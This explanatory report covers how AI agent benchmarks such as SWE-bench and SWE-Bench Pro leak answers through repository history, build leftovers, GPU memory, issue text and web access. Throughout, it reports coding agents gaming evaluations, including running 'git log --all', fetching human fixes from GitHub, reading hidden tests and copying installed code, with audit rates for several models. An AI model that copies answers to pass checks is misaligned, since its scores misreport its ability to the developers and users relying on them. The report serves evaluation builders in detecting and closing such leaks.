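# Hidden context, narrow graders and answer leakage in the design of AI agent evaluations

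## What an agent evaluation measures and how its score can mislead

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools. It can run commands, edit files, open web pages or call other programs. After each step it reads the result and takes another, until it completes the task or stops without finishing. An agent evaluation gives an agent a set of tasks under controlled conditions and reports the share it completed. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that many groups run so they can compare results.

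Each item in an evaluation is a task. In a simple example from Zhu's talk *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, a customer wants a flight from San Francisco to Detroit on a certain day for at most $350. That request is the *instruction*. The *environment* is everything the agent can reach while it works, here perhaps a mock airline website and its database. The *tools* are the actions the agent can take, such as searching and booking. The task's author also has a *reference solution*, an answer known to be right, and a *grader*, a program or second model that inspects the result and returns pass or fail. Another program, the *harness*, starts the environment, runs the agent, calls the grader and stores the result. It usually also keeps a *transcript*, the full record of the agent's messages, commands and their results.

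A grader can mark a multiple-choice exam by comparing each answer with a key. An agent's output may be a changed database, a program or a page of text, so each benchmark needs its own way to decide whether the agent succeeded, as Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. Some graders look for a phrase in the agent's reply, some compare the final state of a database with the expected one, and some run the agent's code.

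### One SWE-bench task from start to finish

SWE-bench, introduced by Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), is the coding benchmark that auditors have examined most closely. Its tasks come from GitHub, where programmers keep a project's files and history in a repository. Users report bugs or request features in posts called issues, and programmers respond with pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that the maintainers had accepted, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's test files. They then ran the tests before and after each change and dropped every candidate in which no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

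In each surviving pull request, the changes to test files become the task's hidden tests, which the model never sees. The remaining changes become the reference solution, often called the gold patch. A patch is a file that lists lines to remove and lines to add.

One of these tasks, matplotlib-24362, comes from a library for drawing charts. A user had filed an issue reporting that two settings, `sharex` and `sharey`, accept `True` and `False` but raise an error when given 1 or 0, which many programmers use to mean the same thing. The text of that issue is the instruction. To keep the answer out of it, Jimenez and colleagues include later comments on an issue only if they were written before work on the fix began. The environment is the repository as it stood just before the human fix, with the software it needs installed.

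The published attempt is by Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023. The researchers gave the model the files that the human fix had edited and asked for a patch in a single reply, so it was not an agent run in today's sense. An agent today gets the whole repository and a command line. It has to find the faulty function itself, and it can reproduce the error and test its change before submitting. The steps after submission are the same in both cases.

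Claude 2 found that the function checked whether the setting was a `bool`, and it widened the check to accept any value equal to 1 or 0. The harness then reset the repository to its state before the fix, added the hidden tests, applied the model's patch and ran the tests. One test, called fail-to-pass, fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The other 39, called pass-to-pass, passed before and should still pass, which guards against a patch that breaks something else. All 40 passed, so the task counted as resolved, but a single failure would have meant no credit.

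The human programmer had instead treated every value that is not text as true or false, so the two versions behave differently on inputs that the issue never mentions. With `sharey=2`, the human version draws the chart and Claude 2's version still raises an error. Either is a reasonable fix for the issue, but if the maintainers had tested a value of 2, the grader would have failed Claude 2 for not doing something that nobody had asked for. If they had tested only `sharey`, a patch that omitted `sharex` would have passed. Maintainers write such tests to check a particular fix, but SWE-bench uses them to judge every other fix a model might produce, which causes much of the trouble with coding benchmarks.

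Many published scores are for SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company had software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three engineers on each task, and in 2024 released 500 that seemed free of unfair tests and vague instructions.

### Task validity and outcome validity

An evaluation is meant to let people infer an agent's ability from its grade. Zhu and colleagues give two conditions for this inference. *Task validity* holds if an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. *Outcome validity* holds if the grader returns a pass if and only if the agent solved the task. Their checklist for benchmark builders is based on these two conditions.

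Each "if and only if" can fail in either direction. Task validity fails when an agent without the ability being tested can complete the task through a shortcut, or when a capable agent cannot complete it, for example because a website the task relies on has changed. Outcome validity fails when incorrect work passes or correct work does not.

Hidden context and answer leakage undermine task validity. Hidden context is any information in the agent's environment that helps with the task but that the designers did not mean to provide. Answer leakage is the more serious case, in which the agent gets the reference solution or enough of it to pass. In SWE-bench, for example, Jimenez and colleagues copied each repository with its complete history, branches and tags, so that nobody could later alter or delete a task's starting point. That history also includes the later human fix. Unless the harness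 removes everything after the starting point, an agent can find the fix and copy it. The program then works and the tests rightly pass, so outcome validity is intact, but the pass is not evidence that the agent can repair software. The same problem arises when a model remembers the fix from its training data, even if it never looks in the repository's history.

Narrow graders undermine outcome validity because they check only part of what success requires or accept only one form of it. Of the imagined tests for the chart library, the one that left out `sharex` would pass incomplete work, and the one that required the value 2 would reject a sound repair.

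Some faults fit more than one category. τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, includes requests that the airline's rules forbid, such as changing a ticket that does not allow changes. The agent should refuse, so the grader checks that the database has not changed. An agent that does nothing therefore passes these tasks, which make up 38% of the airline set. Zhu and colleagues count this as a fault in task validity, because an agent needs no knowledge of the ticket rules to pass, but they also list it as a grading fault, because an unchanged database is too easy a target. Both classifications seem right. The distinction matters mainly for repairs, because closing a leak means changing the environment and widening a narrow grader means changing the tests.

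### How grading errors move the score

A little algebra shows what these faults do to the final figure. Let *c* be the share of tasks that an agent truly solved. Let *r* be the false rejection rate, the share of solved tasks that the grader fails, and *w* the false acceptance rate, the share of unsolved tasks that it passes. The observed score *S* is then

S = c(1 − r) + (1 − c)w

and, turned round,

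c = (S − w) / (1 − r − w),

as long as *r* and *w* add up to less than 1. If they add up to exactly 1, solved and unsolved tasks pass equally often and the score carries no information.

The correction comes from medicine, where Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who are ill, and gave the adjustment. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, applied it to language models that grade other models' answers. The arithmetic is the same when the grader is a set of tests. If an agent's score is to stand for ability, "truly solved" has to mean solved by the ability being measured, so a copied answer that passes counts toward *w*, even though the copied code works.

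Suppose an agent truly solves 300 of 500 tasks, so c = 0.60. If the grader fails 20% of good solutions (r = 0.20) and passes 10% of bad ones (w = 0.10), it fails 60 of the 300 good solutions and passes 20 of the 200 bad ones. The agent gets 260 passes and a score of S = 0.52, eight percentage points below c. Someone who knew both error rates could recover c by computing (S − w) / (1 − r − w) = (0.52 − 0.10) / 0.70 = 0.60.

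Now suppose r = 0.15 and w = 0.225. The grader fails 45 good solutions and passes 45 bad ones, so there are still 300 passes and the score, S = 0.60, is exactly right. Yet 90 grades are wrong, compared with 80 in the first case. A grader that makes more errors can thus still produce an accurate score. But anyone who uses the individual grades, for instance to study which kinds of task an agent fails at, will be relying on data in which almost one grade in five is wrong.

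The agreement is also a coincidence that depends on this agent's true score. Lee and colleagues show that a grader with fixed error rates overrates agents below a certain true score and underrates those above it. In the notation used here, that score is *w* / (*r* + *w*), or 0.60 in the second case. The same grader would give an agent that truly solves 30% of the tasks a score of 41%, and one that solves 80% a score of 72.5%, so a real gap of 50 points shrinks to about 31. The two agents still rank in the right order, as they always will if *r* and *w* are the same for every agent and add up to less than 1.

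### Why one correction cannot serve all agents

Correcting even one agent's score is laborious, because people have to check a sample of results by hand to estimate *r* and *w*. Measuring them once for each benchmark and using those values to correct every score on the leaderboard would be more convenient. The sample's uncertainty also carries over into the corrected score. In the first example, the raw score of 0.52 on 500 tasks has a margin of sampling error of about 4 points either way. When the error rates are estimated from a separate sample of 50 solved and 50 unsolved tasks, the corrected score of 0.60 has a margin of about 12 points, according to the variance formula that Lee and colleagues give.

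The error rates depend on the agent as much as on the grader. A more capable agent searches its environment more thoroughly and is more likely to find a leaked answer, which raises its *w*. Memory of training data can lower *r*. OpenAI found signs that models exposed to SWE-bench problems in training pass more often because they have learned details that the tests require but the instructions omit.

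Differences of this kind can reverse a ranking. The first agent, with c = 0.60, r = 0.20 and w = 0.10, scores 0.52. Suppose a second agent truly solves only 55% of the tasks and has the same *r*, but finds enough leaked answers to raise its *w* to 0.30. It scores 0.575 and ranks above the first. Correcting its score with the first agent's error rates gives 0.68, which is further from the true 0.55 than the raw score is.

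*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports an example of this in real data, though it involved exam questions graded by a model, not agents or test suites. On biology questions, Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points better than Qwen 2.5. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma (1 − r − w = 0.09) than for Qwen (0.38). Raw grades put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same pair of error rates for both models put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval far from zero. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the same formula then gave an interval from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, too wide to be useful. The interval was so wide because the formula divides by 1 − r − w, which magnifies small errors in the estimates when it is close to zero.

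The evidence for coding agents is less direct. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) added tests to SWE-bench Verified and repaired the program that reads the test results, which changed the rank of 24.4% of the leaderboard's entries. The stricter tests in *SWE-ABS* (2026) moved the second-place agent to first. In *Probe to Generate* (2026), additional tests cut the scores of ten leading agents by 4.2% to 9.0%. Part of that spread could come from differences in *c*, since an agent with more unsolved tasks has more chances of a false pass. But if the agents had equal error rates, their order would have stayed the same, apart from chance, and it changed in both *UTBoost* and *SWE-ABS*.

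### What depends on the scores

OpenAI says that SWE-bench Verified scores have become standard in announcements of new frontier models, and that tracking the kind of ability the benchmark measures is part of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks from its own models. When scores inform decisions about releasing or choosing a model, the direction of an error matters as much as its size. False rejections in a test of hacking skill make a model look safer to release than it is. A firm choosing a model to maintain its software is hurt more by false acceptances, because they lead it to trust incorrect work.

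Graders are also used to train models. In reinforcement learning, developers let a model attempt tasks many times and adjust it towards whatever passed, often using the same sort of tests as benchmarks. Training therefore makes the model more likely to take a shortcut that the grader wrongly accepted, and less likely to produce a correct solution that it rejected.

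## Answers and clues left in the task environment

Benchmarks such as SWE-bench turn finished work into tasks. A programmer may have fixed a bug in 2019, but the benchmark builder assembles the environment afterwards, often years later, from material that already includes the fix. To recreate the programmer's situation, the builder has to return the project to its earlier state and remove everything that came later. Several coding benchmarks restored the earlier state but removed only some of the later material.

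### How a reset repository keeps the fix

Most software projects store their history in Git, a program that saves each change as a *commit*. Every commit holds the identifier of the one before it, so a reader can follow the chain back to the start of the project but not forward. Git keeps track of the newest commits with named pointers called *references*. These include branches, which move as programmers add commits, and tags, which stay where they are and usually mark releases.

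When a harness resets a repository to the commit before a fix, Git moves one branch pointer back and restores the old files, but it does not delete the later commits. The fix remains in the `.git` folder, and any later release tag still leads to it. A builder who checks the environment with `git log` sees nothing wrong, because that command lists only the current commit and its ancestors. `git log --all` starts from every reference, so it also lists the later commits.

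Adams, Patankar and Martin (2026), in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, published the commands one agent used to find an existing fix for its task. The task came from Ansible, a tool for configuring servers. The agent searched all references for commits that mentioned `ensure_type` and found one that fixed the problem it had been given. It listed the files the commit had changed, then printed the whole change. It openly described the search as a way to find a reference implementation.

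Commits can remain in a Git repository after the references to them are deleted. Git keeps a private log of where its references have pointed, called the reflog, and it stores commits that no reference reaches until a clean-up removes them. An agent that learns the identifier of such a commit can still print it. Rajendhran's *Preventing agents from cheating on our custom SWE-Bench* describes a fuller procedure, used for a benchmark that the company Superconductor built from its own pull requests. Before the agent starts, the harness removes the address of every online copy and every reference except the benchmark's own branch. It then empties the reflog and deletes the commits that nothing reaches.

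### Why the leak came back after repairs

SWE-bench's maintainers had written code that they believed was enough to hide later Git history, but in 2025 users found agents running `git log --all` and reading the fixes. The maintainers then removed later history from the benchmark's images, the saved copies of an environment from which a harness starts each run. They did more clean-up in early 2026, according to Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, an audit by the coding-tool company Cursor.

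Other benchmarks had copied the method and the fault with it. In 2025, a user reported the leak in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind from Scale AI. Adams and colleagues also found it in Multi-SWE-bench and SWE-PolyBench and, to a lesser extent, in SWE-bench Multilingual. SWE-bench Multilingual still leaked because its builders deleted the other branches but left the tags. One tag on a release that came after the fix is enough to reveal the fix, because that release's commit history includes it.

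The published SWE-PolyBench images were clean, but the code for building them was not, so rebuilding them brought the leak back. Old images can also keep a leak after the code is fixed, and Cursor's own tests used SWE-bench images that predated the repair. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* warns that the official images for running SWE-Bench Pro in Harbor, a widely used harness, may still have the fault. Adams and colleagues sent corrections to the benchmarks and to the Harbor code that runs them, because a tester might get the environment from either place.

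### What a person would have known

An agent that finds a fix on another branch and applies it is doing what good programmers do, since in a real project it would be foolish to rewrite a fix that a colleague had already finished. The agent also has no reliable way of knowing that its environment is supposed to represent a day in 2019. Running Git commands is therefore a poor sign of cheating. All 339 attempts that Rajendhran audited ran them, but only 49 retrieved the answer.

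A better test is whether a person doing this job at that moment would have had the information. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own evaluations, says a model in SWE-bench Verified gets the repository as it was before the fix and the text of the issue, which fits this test. Earlier history passes because a maintainer could have looked up who last changed a line, why, and how the project had dealt with similar bugs. Any later history fails, however the model reaches it. Project documentation can pass or fail. The manual stored in the repository at that commit was available to the maintainer, but today's manual may describe the corrected behaviour, and the release notes for the next version may name the bug.

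The test leaves some awkward cases. Suppose another programmer had already put half a fix on a separate branch when the work began. The maintainer could have seen it, so it belongs in a faithful environment, but an agent that finishes someone else's fix has shown less than one that worked it out alone. Information can therefore belong in the environment even if including it means the task no longer measures the intended ability.

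Builders who apply the test strictly keep earlier history and remove the rest. Superconductor does this, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* methods page describes a similar rule that cuts the history at the date of the original issue. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) removed commits later than the pull request from the tasks it uses to train coding models.

Others remove the earlier commits as well. Cursor's stricter harness and the Center for AI Safety's version of SWE-Bench Pro both give the agent a new repository with a single commit, then restore the original history for grading. This is easier to verify, since a builder just has to check that the repository contains only one commit. But a maintainer would have had the earlier history, so any task that depends on knowing why the code looks as it does becomes harder than the real job. The Center for AI Safety also keeps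 the old history in the same container, under an obscure folder name, where an agent that searched the whole disk could find it unless file permissions prevented it.

A builder can also tell the agent what is off limits. Adams and colleagues added a sentence to SWE-Bench Pro's instructions forbidding the use of online solutions and copying from other branches, tags or logs. In early tests on a version of their model that was especially prone to such copying, the sentence reduced the behaviour but did not end it. They also value the sentence because it removes vague instructions as an excuse, so a developer can fairly penalise an agent that breaks the rule.

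### What leaked history did to scores

Poolside, the company where Adams and colleagues work, noticed the leak when its Laguna M.1 model's score on SWE-Bench Pro rose by 20%, to about 64%, over one weekend of training. That score would have put the model first on the leaderboard, ahead of much larger ones, but its results on other benchmarks had not risen similarly. The team traced the rise to history left in the task images. Because the model was being trained with reinforcement learning, each copied fix that passed made it more likely to search the history again. Adams and colleagues give no score for the same model in the repaired environment, so it is unclear how much of the 64% came from copying. After the repair, agents went on looking for the fixes online.

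IQuest-Coder, an open model released around the start of 2026, first scored 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified in tests by its developers. They had used outdated images in which the model could read later commits, and when they repeated the evaluation in the official environment, it scored 76.2%, according to aicybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1*, a review of the model. The difference is 26 of the 500 tasks, a few of which could be due to chance, since an agent rarely solves exactly the same tasks twice. The first score would have put the model about four points ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 77.2%, but the corrected score put it one point behind.

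Superconductor's benchmark shows a larger effect on rank. Rajendhran's 339 attempts covered 38 combinations of model, settings and harness on ten pull requests. Agents retrieved the answer in 49 attempts, reusing it directly in 32 and relying on it to write their own version in 17. Grok 4.5 accounted for 20 of the 49, though it made only 30 attempts in total. One Grok configuration fell from first to eighth after Superconductor closed the routes to the answers and repeated the affected runs. The size of the fall is uncertain because each configuration had only about ten tasks, so its rank could move several places by chance. Part of the fall is also due to a different leak, because agents used GitHub's search or command-line tools in 12 of the 49 attempts, and Superconductor blocked GitHub at the same time.

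Models differ widely in how often they exploit Git history. In *DeepSWE*, a conference talk on the benchmark of the same name from Datacurve, a company that sells training data, Shi (2026) said that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to recover the fix from Git history 25% of the time and Opus 4.7 did so 18% of the time. Gemini models averaged about 1%, and the team saw no attempts by GPT models. Shi did not say how many attempts succeeded or how many runs the figures cover. The figures come from Datacurve's own trials and from runs on SWE-Bench Pro, where Shi said the behaviour was frequent, so they do not measure cheating on DeepSWE. DeepSWE's 113 tasks are original and have no published fix to recover, but version 1.1 still removes every commit except the one the agent starts from.

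Datacurve's figures do not establish lasting traits of each company's models. In Superconductor's audit, newer GPT-5.6 models produced 16 of the 49 contaminated attempts, while Claude Code running Fable 5 produced one. Jain audited 731 runs of Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro and found history mining in 9%, half the rate that Shi gave for Opus 4.7. The agent had an easier route in Jain's audit, where it found the fix on the public web in 57% of runs.

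Searching a repository's history doesn't distort the score if the history contains no answers. In the Qwen Team's repaired training environments, 21% of attempts still searched the history, but those attempts passed 56.6% of the time, compared with 60.0% for all attempts. Agents may search the history more often on difficult tasks, which would hide a small benefit. A large benefit is unlikely, because attempts that retrieved solution material by other means passed 72.3% of the time.

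### Copies and clues outside the history

Even when a repository's history is clean, the answer can survive elsewhere, because building and installing software both make copies of it. If a benchmark builder installs a working project and then deletes a feature for the agent to reimplement, the installed copy still has the feature.

In *MACO-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models to add whole features to existing projects. During training, the models recovered the missing code from packaged versions of the software, from the cache of an installation program called Conda, and from `build/lib`, a folder that Python tools create when they build a project. In one task from FeatureBench, a public benchmark for this kind of work, the model found a second source folder next to the one it was meant to edit, copied the code across, and then only had to repair some import errors.

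In one early training run, models recovered code in this way in 12.33% of all attempts on CodeWorld, the researchers' own collection of feature tasks, and in 42.84% of the attempts that earned a reward. An attempt with recovered code was therefore about 5.3 times as likely to earn a reward as one without. The tasks were hard for models of this size, and the screening model failed all eight tries on 2,566 of the 3,122 tasks screened. When honest successes are so rare, even a modest amount of copying can account for a large share of the rewarded attempts a model learns from. Zhang and colleagues removed the build products, the installed copies and the parallel folders as well as the Git history.

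Sometimes the builder puts the answer directly in the environment. Harnesses commonly create an environment from a Dockerfile, which lists what to install and which files to copy in. Bercovich (2026), a reviewer for the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench, warns in the guide *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* that the agent can generally read anything the Dockerfile creates or copies. A reference solution or expected output added this way is available from the first step. Terminal-Bench keeps its tests in a separate folder, which the harness copies in just before grading.

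An answer can also remain in a computer's memory without being in any file. In KernelBench, models write fast programs for graphics chips, and the grader compares each program's output with that of a reference program. Graphics memory normally keeps its contents after a program releases it. If a grader runs the reference first and then releases the memory, a submission can request a block of the same size, write nothing to it and return the correct answer that was already there. Clearing the memory between the two programs, or running the submission first, prevents this.

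Other leftovers reveal only that an answer exists. One SWE-bench Multilingual task comes from a 2019 issue in jq, a command-line program for processing data. Jain reports that the agent tried to reproduce the bug with the installed copy of jq but could not, because the builders had made the image after the bug was fixed and the installed version worked correctly. The agent inferred that someone had already solved the problem and went looking for the solution. A programmer in 2019 would have seen the bug. The newer version made a legitimate step fail and pointed the agent to a shortcut.

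### Solutions written into the instruction

The instruction can contain the answer, since people who report a bug sometimes include the code that would fix it. In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) examined 251 passing patches from SWE-agent with GPT-4, which then led the SWE-bench leaderboard. Three of the researchers independently compared each patch with the human fix and read the discussion around the issue. In 82 cases, or 33%, the issue or its comments gave the solution. The report for one task, sympy-16669, included the exact patch.

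Those 82 passes account for 3.6 percentage points of the agent's published score of 12.47%. *SWE-Bench+* also discards patches that passed only because the tests were weak, and it gives two different scores for what remains, 3.97% and 5.49%. The lower score corresponds to the 91 patches that the reviewers judged correct, out of 2,294 tasks. The higher score matches the 126 patches left after subtracting the 160 rejected patches from the 286 that the leaderboard had counted as resolved. Those 126 include 35 patches with no confirmation in the logs that all tests passed, so 3.97% is the more consistent figure.

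Human review did not remove the problem from SWE-bench Verified, where 37 of the same agent's 112 passes (again 33%) had a solution in the issue or the comments. This is not surprising, because OpenAI's reviewers were looking for unfair tests and vague instructions, and an issue that includes the fix is not vague.

The 33% figure is probably too high as an estimate of how often agents were given the solution. Aleithan and colleagues counted solutions in the comments on the grounds that models see them, but according to Epoch AI, a SWE-bench Verified sample contains only the title and body of the issue. The published count does not separate solutions in the comments from those in the issue itself. Even when a solution was visible, the agent may not have needed it. Finding out would require rerunning the same tasks with the solution removed from the text.

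A fix proposed in an issue is legitimate information if the standard is what a person would have known, because the maintainer read the same issue. The maintainer then had to check whether the suggestion was right, which takes some skill but much less than finding the fault. A builder who wants to measure the harder skill has to drop such tasks or rewrite their instructions, because cleaning the environment leaves the proposed fix in the instructions.

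### State, notes and simulated people

Agents vary from one attempt to the next, so evaluators often run each task several times and average the results. This only works if every attempt starts from the same state. If the harness reuses a working folder, the second attempt may find the first one's finished code there. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of solving a task unaided, and every attempt after its first success finds and reuses that solution. Its expected pass rate over five attempts is then 61%. The five results also look independent, though all of them may come from one solution.

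Leftover state can also lower a score. In a mock airline, an earlier attempt may have taken the last seat on the flight that the next attempt is supposed to book. The harness therefore has to reset the database and any other service the agent can change, as well as restore the files.

Some agents keep notes between sessions or load "skill" files with written advice for particular kinds of work. An experienced programmer also brings general knowledge to a new bug, and perhaps knowledge of the project, but has not already fixed that bug and written down how. If developers let an agent build up its notes while they tuned it on the benchmark's own tasks, the notes can contain answers. A prompt that includes a few solved examples can too, if its writer took them from the test set. Inspecting the task's environment will not reveal either problem, because the notes and prompt come with the agent.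 Evaluators also have to inspect the notes and prompt, and draw both from tasks that they do not score.

Customer-service benchmarks include a customer, usually played by a second language model following a script. When a customer asks for a trip to Detroit, a competent booking clerk would ask about the date and budget before searching. If the simulated customer volunteers everything in the first message, the agent can pass without asking, and the benchmark no longer tests whether agents gather the information they need. A clerk would eventually have learned the same facts, so the leak here is that the agent receives them too early. The script has to specify what the customer says unprompted and what the customer reveals only when asked, and evaluators can check the transcript to see whether the model followed it.

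## Answers found online during a run

An agent with a network connection can download the answer even after the copies in its environment have been removed. For tasks taken from public projects, the human-written fix is usually still on GitHub, both in the pull request that introduced it and in later versions of the code.

*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes one such run. The task was to repair a flaw in xz, a Go package, in which the function `ReadUvarint` could read input without limit. The agent was Claude Code with its default settings, which include tools for searching the web and opening pages. Its first four actions after reading the bug report were web requests about `ReadUvarint`, the last of which opened the human-written fix. Eleven turns later, the agent submitted a patch that took the same approach, and it cited the page it had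 read. The patch passed the developer's test and stopped the sample attack.

An agent can also clone the whole project from GitHub, use GitHub's programming interface to see which files a pull request changed, or download a later release of the package that includes the fix. In Cursor's audit, Jain found one agent reading a copy of SWE-bench that displayed the gold patch and the hidden tests. Another obtained the test files and wrote the exact error message they required into its code. When Adams and colleagues blocked GitHub, agents turned, not always successfully, to web archives, the code-hosting site Bitbucket and package registries, the public stores from which programmers install software.

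Tasks that don't come from a public project can have answers online too. One task in Terminal-Bench 2.0 asks the agent to work out the moves played in a video of the text game *Zork*. Adams and colleagues cite a run in which GPT-5.4 searched a speedrunning site for the route used in the video.

A model can look up an answer during a run only if the environment allows it, so its score on the same tasks can change with the network settings. A fix memorised in training is available in every run, whatever the harness blocks. Choosing recent tasks is a common defence against memorisation, but it doesn't prevent lookup, because the model can find fixes that appeared after its training ended. Web requests also show up in the transcript, while a remembered fix may look like ordinary work.

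An agent that cannot find an answer online may use one it has memorised instead. Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcutting the Fix*, ran three open models on SWE-bench Multilingual with and without network access, and had a panel of judging models classify any shortcuts. Removing network access ended successful retrieval, but the share of runs in which remembered code helped the agent rose for all three models, in one case from 20.7% to 33.9%. A score obtained without network access can therefore still include some memorised answers.

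### Cursor's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

Cursor's June 2026 study is the best-known attempt to measure retrieval in a leading model. For the study, Jain had an auditing model read 731 transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8, run at its highest effort setting on SWE-Bench Pro, and judge whether the agent had retrieved the known answer. The auditor was given the task and everything the agent did, but not the grade. It found that the agent had retrieved the fix in 63% of the successful runs, mostly from the public web and otherwise from the project's history.

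Jain then repeated the evaluation with sealed runs, in which the harness closes known routes to the answer. Each agent got a repository without its history and could connect only to selected package registries. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The score of Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. Jain reports generally smaller falls for GPT models.

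The study gives fuller figures for SWE-bench Multilingual. The ranks in this table are out of the 18 combinations of model and effort setting that Jain lists.

| Model and effort | Standard run | Sealed run | Fall in points | Rank, standard | Rank, sealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.8% | 80.5% | 4.3 | 3 | 3 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 | 9 | 18 |
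| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.0% | 75.2% | 3.8 | 10 | 11 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 | 11 | 13 |
| Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 | 15 | 8 |

Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 4.6 shrinks from 14.8 to 6.0 points, so more than half of the apparent improvement depended on the open environment. Composer 2.5 drops from ninth place to last.

Jain concludes that newer, more sophisticated models exploit these routes far more often. The Claude models in the table fit that pattern, but the GPT models do not. More effort did not always lead to a larger drop: Opus 4.8 lost 5.2 points at its lowest effort setting, 3.8 at "high" and 9.1 at the maximum. Attempts also became more frequent when Jain told the model to keep working without stopping.

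Cursor has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells a coding tool, trains a model that competes with the others in the study, and recommends evaluations built from private code, such as its own CursorBench. Evidence that public benchmarks are unreliable supports that recommendation. However, Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, had the largest fall in score on SWE-Bench Pro, and Jain says the company does not treat the model's standard score there as reliable. Unlike the 63% figure, the falls in score don't depend on the auditing model's judgement.

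### How many copied passes needed copying

Opus 4.8's score fell by only 14 points despite a 63% retrieval rate. If every copied pass had depended on copying, the score would have dropped to about 32%.

SWE-Bench Pro has 731 public tasks. Assuming one run on each, a score of 87.1% is about 637 passes, and 63% of those is about 401 passes with retrieval, leaving 236 without. The sealed score of 73.0% is about 534 passes, or 103 fewer. If all the lost passes came from runs that had retrieved the fix, then

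401 − 103 = 298, and 298 / 401 ≈ 0.74.

Roughly three quarters of the retrieving runs would have passed anyway.

This estimate assumes that the auditor classified the runs correctly, that the standard score comes from those same runs, and that none of the 236 other passes would have failed in a sealed run. It also assumes that the sealed harness removed every route to the answer and nothing the agent legitimately needed. The open package registries may have left one route, because a later release of a package can contain the fix. If so, some sealed passes still used retrieval, and the true share is below three quarters. If the agent lost documentation it needed, some of the 103 failures were unrelated to copying, and the share is higher. Some runs that would have passed anyway may also have relied on memory.

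Scale AI, which made SWE-Bench Pro, has a more direct figure. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that a frontier model copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of those tasks, or 68%. This comparison follows the affected tasks themselves, so it doesn't require a guess about where the lost passes came from. The 68% is probably slightly too low, because an agent that passes a difficult task once may fail the next attempt by chance. A comparison that starts from solved tasks counts those losses but leaves out tasks that the agent failed the first time and would pass on a second attempt.

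SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a separate repair of the same benchmark by Zheng, Shang and colleagues (2026), blocks code-hosting sites, hides test files and revises 102 tasks, according to Dan and colleagues. With leakage blocked, 186 of one model's passes became failures and 15 of its failures became passes. Two runs of an unchanged agent should on average produce equal numbers of changes each way, so the net loss of 171 is a better measure of the leak than the 186. If the comparison covered all 731 tasks, the score fell by about 23 points, more than Opus 4.8's did in Cursor's study. Dan and colleagues don't report how many passes had used retrieval, so readers can't work out how many needed it.

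Ludwig and colleagues' experiment allows another check because it also tested an instruction that forbade shortcuts. On SWE-bench Multilingual with the network open, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next passed using a shortcut in 72.1% of all runs. The instruction cut that share by 66.4 points, to 5.7%, but the model's score fell by only 12.7 points, from 89.6% to 76.9%. By the same arithmetic, about 81% of the shortcut runs would have passed without the shortcut. The figures for the other two models, GLM-5.3-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, are 80% and 78%. These shortcuts included memorised code as well as retrieved fixes, so the comparison with Cursor's result is not exact.

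The estimates for coding agents therefore range from about two thirds to four fifths. An agent often looks up a fix that it could have written. Someone choosing a model to repair private software should use the sealed score, because that software has no published fixes. The share of passes with retrieval, 63%, matters more to someone who wants to train a model on these transcripts or study how agents repair software, because most of the successful examples show an agent finding an answer. Retrieval also distorts comparisons between models most on the tasks that some of them cannot solve unaided, which are the tasks that separate strong models from weaker ones.

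### Search agents and answer keys

Agents that search the web to answer evaluation questions can find those questions online with the answers attached. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) calls this *search-time contamination* and defines it as retrieving clues to an answer from material derived from the evaluation set, such as a copy of the exam. Using a general chemistry page to help answer a chemistry question is ordinary research and does not count as contamination.

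Han and colleagues tested three search agents from Perplexity. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions, each agent retrieved a copy of the dataset from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets and models, on about 3.4% of the questions. The rate was around 1% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers, and between 1.9% and 4.2% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. When the researchers blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%. If that means 15 percentage points, the effect on the overall Humanity's Last Exam score was only about half a point.

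The detector missed a lot because it looked only for Hugging Face addresses containing the benchmark's name. When another test limited searches to pages from before each benchmark's release, scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA fell. Some of the useful material was therefore published after the benchmarks, but it may not all have been leaked answers.

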